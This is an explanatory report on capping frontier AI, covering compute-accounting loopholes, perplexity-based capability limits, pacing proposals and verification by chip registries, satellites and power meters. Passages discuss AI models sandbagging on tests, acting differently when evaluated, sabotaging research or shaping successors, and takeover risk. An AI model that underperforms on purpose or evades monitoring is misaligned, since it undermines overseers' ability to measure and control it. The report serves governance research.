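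The two rules can give very different totals. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, and six for each token it trains on. Suppose a developer uses a model with 70 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, then trains another model of the same size on the best trillion. The generation takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the training takes 4.2 × 10^23. Under the Commission's rule, the total is about 1.8 × 10^24, above MIRI's limit. Under the rule that Erben and colleagues prefer, the total is 4.2 × 10^23, less than half the limit.

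The Commission does not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. That is sensible for text from the internet, but it means a developer near a cap could easily stay under it by publishing its synthetic data. Developers who buy private synthetic data have the separate problem of finding out how much compute the seller used.

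Aguirre goes much further. He would count every computation that could have affected the finished model, including the training of any model that wrote part of its data, and the training of the models behind that one. He would stop tracing back only where a person has significantly changed the material. This would close most of the loopholes, but nobody could calculate the total for a model trained on web pages, since an unknown share of them came from earlier models. Aguirre calls this total the "ground truth" and expects regulators to use approximations alongside it. For a single network trained on human data, his approximation is the training compute as developers usually report it.

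A developer can obtain much of a large model's ability for far less compute by training a small model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, but Aguirre does. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the larger model during distillation, but not the compute used to train it.

The choice matters most for a cap set below the size of existing models. If a developer used 5 × 10^23 FLOP to distil a new model from one as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the new model would be well under MIRI's limit by the Commission's method. Aguirre's method would put it at almost 40 times the limit, because it also counts the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model. The Commission's method would therefore let developers keep passing on the abilities of models trained before the ban, while Aguirre's would forbid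 distillation from any model already above the cap, however small the new one was.

The Commission and Aguirre both exclude failed experiments from the training compute they count, and Erben and colleagues agree. Developers run many small trials before a large run, and what they learn is as useful to the field as to any one model. Counting these trials would also penalize developers for preparing carefully.

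However, both exclusions assume that people do the learning. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", and Aguirre excludes trials discarded "on the basis of human judgment". If a program ran a thousand trials and chose the best settings itself, a strict reading of either rule would count all thousand. A developer that automated its research could therefore exceed the cap without making its final run any larger.

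Developers can merge several trained models by combining their parameters into one model. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all of them. Erben and colleagues do the same for models that share a base model, but count the base model's compute only once.

Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer combines separately trained models into a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the model work on each token. If ten models of 10^25 FLOP each go into one mixture, the Commission's rule gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25, because they argue that the combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already have. They concede that a developer could hide compute by combining a large model with many slightly smaller ones, but have seen no evidence that anyone does. Developers would have much more reason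 to try this under a prohibition.

A cap on training operations would not combine the compute of models that stay separate, even if software sends each question to the most suitable one. A developer could therefore build a service from ten models that are each just below the cap.

The Commission counts every floating-point operation as one, whether the chips use 16-bit numbers or faster 8-bit ones. A developer who switches to lower-precision numbers therefore finishes sooner but gets no extra operations under the cap. Erben and colleagues support this counting rule because, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

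Whether a cap covers integer arithmetic depends on its wording. SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations", but the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. If a developer found a way to do most of its training with integers, a cap on floating-point operations might not apply to most of the work.

Some experimental models already replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual operation count for these models could fall by a factor of about 38. But they base this factor on the energy the operations use rather than their number, which conflicts with their own advice to count all operations equally. A treaty that adopted the factor would allow developers using this technique to do about 38 times as much training.

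SB 53 leaves most of these questions open. It specifies only that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Two companies with identical projects could interpret it differently in good faith.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Once the rule is clear, the developer can estimate the operations from the hardware or from the design of the model.

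The hardware method calculates training compute as C = N × P × U × T, where N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip, U is utilisation and T is training time. The peak speed must be the one for the number format used in training, or the result can be wrong by a factor of two.

The parameter method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

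Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

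This is 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of the American ones, but more than six times MIRI's limit. The developer would have to stop after about 2.4 trillion tokens under MIRI's ban, but could continue to about 24 trillion under a limit of 10^25 operations.

The hardware method should give a similar estimate. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would perform this many operations in about three months, or 4.4 million chip-hours.

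Before training starts, the parameter method requires only the plan for the run, but the hardware method also requires a forecast of utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about the model's design and data, which companies guard closely. The hardware method also gives an outside inspector more to check.

### Where the two estimates differ

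Erben and colleagues compared both estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. An earlier comparison by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found differences of up to a factor of two.

Some of the gap comes from computation that the simple formula omits. A language model compares the tokens in a passage with one another, which takes more computation as the passage gets longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on very long texts for only about 5% of its training, a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the simple formula. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

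The formula also gives a badly wrong answer if someone enters the wrong number of parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for each token should count. If the model in the example had 700 billion parameters, with 70 billion active for each token, the correct answer would still be 6.3 × 10^24. An inspector who knew only the total size would get 6.3 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the developer had broken a limit of 10^25. A smaller correction applies to parameters that the developer freezes, or leaves unchanged, during part of the training, because they take about four operations per token instead of six while frozen.

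Reinforcement learning and synthetic data cause larger differences, because a formula for training on text leaves out the compute used to generate it. The hardware method counts this compute if the developer generates the text on its own chips, but not if it pays another company to run the model. The method also cannot easily separate different kinds of work on the same chips, which makes a rule with many exclusions harder to apply. For example, the Commission allows developers to exclude the training of a reward model, but a developer who wants to do so needs either separate chips for that training or detailed records.

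Memory-saving methods create a similar problem. To free up memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would add two operations per parameter for each token, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the example. The Commission leaves this recalculation out of the total, so a developer who estimates utilisation from how busy the chips are has to subtract it.

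Agreement between the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate is a real check on the total only if the utilisation figure comes from a separate measurement of what the chips did. Developers usually measure utilisation by comparing the number of tokens a cluster processes per second with the most it could process at peak speed, given the model's design. That calculation already relies on the number of operations per token. If the developer gets this number from the six-operation rule, the two estimates will match automatically, even if both are wrong.

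The Commission lets providers use any estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider who reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25. The methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and a provider whose true total is 1.4 times the reported figure is outside the margin.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and regulators to use an average of the two. Their study's main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together), while the annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower whenever the estimates differ. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. They justify this by noting that compute thresholds are usually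 a factor of ten apart, so even a large error rarely changes which side of a threshold a model is on.

That defence is weaker for a ban, because developers have a reason to train right up to the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations and a developer reports 1.15 × 10^24 by the hardware method and 0.82 × 10^24 by the parameter method. Both kinds of average are below the limit, so the run would be lawful even though one estimate is 15% over. A stricter rule could use the higher estimate. Developers would then have to leave a margin below the limit when planning runs, and those with the poorest records would need the widest margin.

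## Limiting the measured ability of the model

A capability cap avoids most disputes over which operations to count, because it limits what the resulting model can do. The same limit applies whether a developer generated its own training data, distilled an older model or merged several.

### The case for capping ability

Suppose a cap forbids any model that can complete more than half of a set of tasks in writing attack software. Faster chips would let a developer reach that limit sooner, and better algorithms would let it do so with fewer operations, but neither would raise the limit. A cap on training operations, by contrast, allows more capable models as algorithms improve.

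A good test also separates dangerous models from harmless ones better than a count of operations does. A test of chemical design would flag MegaSyn, a small program that proposed chemical weapons agents, but not a very large weather model. But a regulator cannot test every small model. It would probably use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, and would then miss MegaSyn.

### Why ability is hard to cap

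To stop a run before the model exceeds the cap, an inspector has to test copies that the developer saves during training. These copies have not had post-training, so their scores understate how capable the developer could later make them. The inspector would have to do some post-training on each copy before testing it, or stop the run while the scores are still well below the cap.

If the inspector stops the run too late, the forbidden model already exists. The developer has to delete it or guard it, and few developers can guard it well. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, describes American companies as far from secure against theft by foreign states.

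Tests also become outdated. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, it can no longer be used to tell which model is the most capable, and the regulator has to base the cap on a harder one. Pachocki observes that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by about the time of GPT-4, and that giving those early models most modern tests would make little sense. Each time the regulator changes the test, it has to decide which score on the new one matches the old limit, and developers will argue for a higher score.

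A developer near the limit also has a reason to make its model do badly on the test. AI Futures Project calls this sandbagging and thinks auditors could probably detect it. They could fine-tune the model on similar tasks, since a model that only appears to lack a skill should show it after little training. They could also use AI systems to search the developer's research records for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

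The model might also behave differently in a test even if the developer did nothing to cause it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them, and current methods of auditing their behaviour to become less effective. This is a serious problem for a cap, because the models most likely to recognise a test are the ones the cap is meant to stop.

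### Perplexity as the measure

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026 avoids some of these problems by measuring prediction instead of performance on tasks. The test takes text that the model has not seen in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the same quantity without the logarithm:

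L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity = e^L

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token in the passage. If a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

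Pachocki reports the loss, which he also calls log-perplexity. The second column below converts his figures to perplexity, assuming he uses the usual natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 converses fluently |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.2 | recent models gain major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
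| about 0.76 | 2.1 | a model starts to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | further major abilities, of an unknown kind |

The first ChatGPT model and one that does original mathematics score less than a quarter of a point apart. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He also does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. A regulator who set the limit at 0.70 would therefore be acting on a general expectation of danger, without evidence of any specific danger.

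Models do not reach the top of this scale as quickly as they do on an ordinary test, and the measure does not depend on how the developer made progress. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a wave of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring is unlikely to keep up. Such advances would show up directly in the loss.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before exceeding it, with further limits to follow. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of what they might have to achieve, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and they work only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

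The example is the closest the proposal comes to a definite milestone. The proposed cap is voluntary for now, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki sets no number or start date for the first limit. He also does not say who would check the scores. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports common limits and has suggested discussing perplexity under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

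### Four weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself, which Mint quotes at length.

Laboratories cannot easily compare their models' scores, because they use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data. OpenAI's test set is a snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained mostly on biology could do poorly on that code and still be dangerous.

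Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage of 4,000 bytes equally well, with a total loss of 800. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while the one that splits it into 800 longer tokens scores 1.00 and appears much weaker. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that laboratories may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure converts the total loss to bits and divides it by the length of the text in bytes, so both models would score about 0.29.

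Microsoft has already shown that a direct comparison is possible. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Suleyman's announcement that MAI-2 Base, a Microsoft model, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's private code and uses its token system. Other companies would need a shared test set that nobody had trained on.

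The second weakness is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. A legislator could explain a ban on models that write working attack software, but would find it harder to explain a ban on models that predict OpenAI's code with a loss below 0.70. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

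The third is that perplexity does not measure progress made outside pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's own graph differ little, although almost three years separate the models, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's score would have blocked few of the models that OpenAI released over those years. This is the strongest reason to treat perplexity as one part of a cap. Pachocki proposes combining it with "other measurements" but does not specify which.

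The last problem is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, so this floor is above zero, and as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability. For example, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but two-thirds if the floor is 0.65. A drafter who sets the limit at 0.70 cannot tell which of these improvements it would allow.

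A cap would also give developers a reason to want a high loss, whereas today they want a low one. A developer could submit a copy of its model that spreads its probabilities more evenly across the possible tokens, which raises the loss without changing which token is most likely. An inspector could catch this particular trick by rescaling the probabilities to find the model's lowest loss, but would need access to the model.

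### How others received it

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called perplexity a natural metric to base limits on. But the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the graph's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data. The company also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, pointed out that nobody predicted where on the scale each ability would fall.

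Don't Worry About the Vase accepts that scores and abilities have improved together, but questions how much one explains the other, since everything about these models has been improving. This matters for a cap because, if better post-training produced much of the mathematical ability that OpenAI saw at 0.76, a developer could reach the same ability at 0.80 and stay within the limit.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that it prefers evaluations of capability. The blog complains that the company has not named a concrete alternative. It also calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, arguing that even scores that outsiders cannot compare across companies would show how fast each company's models are improving. Publishing scores seems the more achievable use of the metric for now, because it requires no agreement on a limit.

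### The AI Futures Project's four options

AI Futures Project wrote its proposals shortly after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. The group uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. Yet most of its proposals control how developers use their computers, and it uses measurements of ability mainly to adjust those controls.

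Under a temporary pause, the government would forbid developers from improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to require companies to use all their compute to run finished models (inference) for outside customers. This would cap capability at the present level by restricting how companies use an input, compute. A pause needs almost no preparation, but companies could generate training data in advance, and human researchers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

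**Shares of computation.** Companies would have to use set shares of their computation for different purposes, such as at least 70% to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would publish the results and most of the code from the safety research. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used its safety share for other research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

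AI Futures Project would start the safety share at around 5% and raise it once the publication rules were working. Too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would not want to run experiments on secret code they would then have to publish. In its model of the policy, the group assumes the safety work still helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computation would.

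A company could also get around the rule by having an outside customer generate training data and send it back. The group would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the work for customers was genuine.

A fixed percentage is a weak limit on its own, because a company that doubles its hardware also doubles the computation in its 5%. The group therefore wants the government to measure the ability of internal models too, and to adjust the percentages in response. It suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, ideally with some private tests that developers cannot prepare for.

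As an alternative to fixed shares, a rule could let developers use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train and sell more capable models. The rule would use a model's age as a proxy for its ability, which is much harder for an auditor to establish. The group also considers directly limiting the index score of models used for research, but finds this more complicated.

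The group expects this rule to allow faster progress than the shares would at low ability levels and slower progress at high ones, where it thinks the danger is greater. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve the model's own aims. Companies could sell a new model before using it in their own research, so the public would see its abilities early. The group says it has evaluated this idea in less depth than its other proposals.

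Under a limit on risk, outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe in a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. The group considers this the best system if the assessors are competent, because it rewards safer designs as well as slower progress. For example, a company that caught a model trying to influence its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model.

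The group's illustrative limit for each company is about a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per month. The group assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of takeover. Regulation might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each run a 1% monthly risk for 18 months have a combined risk of about 42%, close to that 40%. If the transition took 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. The group compares its limit with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and concedes that 1% is enormously high.

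### How the options compare

AI Futures Project compares the quantities a government could limit. It finds ability, shares of computation and the use of AI in research attractive because all three can be measured and verified, but it considers the pace of progress an imperfect proxy for risk. A fixed share of computation also adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the group thinks time is less valuable.

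A simple rule is harder to abuse. A limit on computation applies to every leading company in the same way, and a breach is a plain fact, which makes it hard for an auditor to excuse. A risk estimate depends on judgement, so companies can press the assessors for a low figure, and a hostile government could use a high one to punish a company it disliked. A capability cap falls in between, because the score is a number but somebody has to choose the tests.

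The group is confident that strict pacing should begin once companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, but they all favour moderate trials now.

The group also estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so limits in one country could gain about a year at most. An international agreement could gain decades, but the computers that developers were not using for research would pile up in the meantime, and progress could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

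### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out principles for American legislation. It includes a rule similar to the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, but with a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an article on a partisan website, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work.

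A waiting period limits how fast models improve, but not how capable they eventually become. Suppose a developer needs 90 days of research with its newest model to produce the next, and makes no progress while it waits. A 14-day wait lengthens each cycle from 90 days to 104, a 90-day wait doubles it to 180, and a nine-month wait makes it about a year. If AI later cuts the research to 10 days, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 100 days, ten times as long as it would otherwise be. The rule therefore has little effect while people do most of the work, but a large effect if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. AI Futures Project expects this to make such rules acceptable to people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen.

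Faster chips and better algorithms cannot shorten the wait, but they can make each new model a bigger advance on the last. Another of Amodei's principles deals with this more directly. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. This would cap capability at release, after the developer had already trained the model.

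Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's restraint. The company says it has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, but nobody outside the company saw the original date. Another problem is that Anthropic decides which work is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work. AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

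Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticises the plan from the opposite side. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei thinks a great deal about controlling AI and not at all about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects rules for frontier companies to favour established firms that can afford the lawyers. His first objection applies most to the parts of the plan that rely on officials' discretion, such as extending a wait or banning a release, and less to a fixed waiting period, which leaves officials less to decide.

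### A limit relative to human ability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting AI's ability itself. According to UA.News, the limit would allow a superintelligence to become smarter than humans, but only by a set amount that could change over time.

To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need to measure how far a model exceeds human ability, and most existing tests do this poorly. A test whose questions people can answer shows when a model has caught up with them, but a model that gets everything right could be slightly better than the best human or vastly better. Harder questions help only if somebody can check the answers. OpenAI's metric does not solve the problem, because a log-perplexity of 0.70 has no known equivalent in human ability.

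## Checking that a limit is kept

A verifier of a cap has to check whether owners have declared all the relevant hardware, and whether the declared hardware did only what its owners say it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in roughly this way. It adds that some rules also require a check on the finished model, such as a test of what it can do.

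Checking a cap on hardware mainly requires a complete list of chips. If a treaty forbids clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, an inspector who knows where all the chips are and how they are connected can judge compliance without knowing what they computed. However, a few proposed hardware limits also depend on how the chips are used. Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a model, and MIRI's definition of a cluster covers separate sites if they work together.

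An operations cap needs both a complete list and an account of what the chips did. Take an owner who declares 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That could be one training run above the limit of 10^25 that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, a few dozen lawful runs, or a year of answering customers' questions, and counting the chips does not show which. Perfect records of the declared chips are no help either if the developer trained the model on chips that nobody declared. The list is nearly enough only for very small owners, whose chips would need years to reach even MIRI's limit of 10^24. (A capability cap needs a complete list too, because nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists.)

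### Finding the hardware

Two taxonomies from 2026 assess the methods for both tasks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Koopmanschap and Barten instead ask how small a facility can become before each method fails.

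| Method | What it helps to establish | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | hardware and its use | currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | hardware and its use | currently deployable for coarse detection |
| Customs and trade data | hardware | currently deployable |
| Chip registry | hardware | near-term |
| Location checks by software | hardware | near-term |
| Cloud companies' billing records | use | currently deployable |
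| Partly re-run training records | use | requires R&D |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | use | requires R&D |

These ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature, and Ansari acknowledges that classified or company research may be further ahead.

A chip registry gives each chip an identifier at the factory and records where it goes until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Few factories can make the chips, so there are few places where tracking has to start. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips technically feasible under a cap at any level, partly because governments could halt production at a handful of plants if tracking failed. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which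 would be enormous if a government wanted to stop the world's supply of AI chips because a shipment was missing.

A new registry would not automatically include chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI did not match to an owner, leaving something like a million. They treat this figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold among the proposed bans, in about a month. Sales records alone therefore cannot rule out a breach of even the loosest ban. But a cluster of that size would need about 1,000 MW and would be very hard to hide.

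To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time is at most 1,500 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Using several servers narrows down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has security features that could support such a check. But a chip that does not answer could be anywhere, so the authority would still need inspectors to look for it.

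Satellites can search for undeclared sites without the host country's permission. In satellite images, a large data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 MW and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but require cooling towers or chillers that are very unusual on a building that small. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level.

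Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of the proposed limits at 40% utilisation.

| Hidden site | Satellite detection without concealment | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | no distinctive sign | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | difficult | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
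| 10,000 H100s | mostly works | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | works | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A site too small for satellites to recognise would need many years to reach 10^27 FLOP but could reach 10^24 in a month. If owners deliberately conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

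Aircraft take more detailed pictures than satellites but need access to the airspace. In power-grid records, data centres are hard to tell apart from other businesses with a steady load, and Ansari finds no published study of how often other work would be mistaken for AI training. A regulator would need to know that error rate before acting on power data.

Site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, compare them with the registry and see how they are connected. But inspections take a lot of labour, and a visit doesn't show an inspector what the chips did the week before. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore describe a stricter regime, in which owners move all their AI chips into monitored facilities with cameras, inspectors and measuring equipment, and the inspectors order the power shut off if doubts remain.

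Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could reliably control declared chips, while Ansari finds that most tools for checking their use internationally are far from ready. Both taxonomies can be right, because governments could cut power to the chips as a last resort, which would prevent any violation. But a cap that lets lawful work continue needs the tools that are not ready.

### Finding out what the hardware did

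Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme from which most methods for checking the use of chips descend. (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind.) The scheme works in four steps:

1. Firmware, the software built into a chip, occasionally saves a copy of the model parameters in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
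3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs. For each saved copy, the developer has to supply the transcript of the run that produced it.
4. The two sides re-run part of the training from the transcript and check that it leads to the saved copy.

An inspector can also use a transcript to calculate the operations in a run. If a saved copy matches no transcript, the chip has taken part in undeclared training.

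Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a share p of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors check k chips, the chance that they find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95% chance of picking at least one that took part. They will catch the developer if that chip's log contains a copy from the run. If the developer used only 100 chips, the inspectors need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

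Shavit combined these logs with tracking of the chip supply, because the logs don't cover training done on chips that inspectors don't know about. He also warned that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them. The scheme can therefore reliably detect only training runs too large to be done on those chips alone.

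Since 2023, researchers have worked on the parts of this scheme, but nobody has a complete system. Ansari says the existing protocols for proving how a model was trained are promising but not proven secure, and finds none that works at the scale of frontier training without prohibitive cost. Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory show that a computation was correct without revealing anything else, but they are still too inefficient to use at that scale.

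Researchers have made more progress on making computations repeatable. Chips can produce slightly different results when they perform the same calculation twice, because rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. An inspector then has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that software for running finished models can already give identical results if the hardware, programs and grouping of requests stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that does this for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

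Re-running a sample of the declared work shows that it took place, but does not show that the chips did nothing else. To check a cap on operations, an inspector also needs the total number of operations the chips performed, to compare with the declared total.

A counter on each chip would be the most direct way to get this total. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them useful for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but too weak against a determined opponent.

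Two designs are meant to be more secure. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors all the chip's instructions and data. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack as of April 2026. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports a much wider range of expert opinion, from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

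### What a power meter can establish

A power meter is an attractive substitute for a counter because it sits outside the chip. An inspector can install it in an existing data centre without having to trust the owner's hardware or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation such a meter could miss. They express the answer as β:

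β = C_hidden ÷ C_capacity

C_hidden is the largest number of undeclared operations that a power reading cannot exclude. C_capacity is the number of operations the machine could perform at peak speed over the same period, in the number format its owner declared. β is C_hidden divided by C_capacity. If β is 0, the reading rules out all undeclared operations, and if β is 1, there could be as many of them as C_capacity. β can exceed 1 because the machine may run faster in another format.

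Every operation uses energy, so an energy meter limits the total amount of computation, but the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, declared 16-bit work took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending on conditions that a meter cannot detect. An inspector has to accept any reading that honest work could produce, so a developer could run the declared work efficiently and use the energy saved for other computation.

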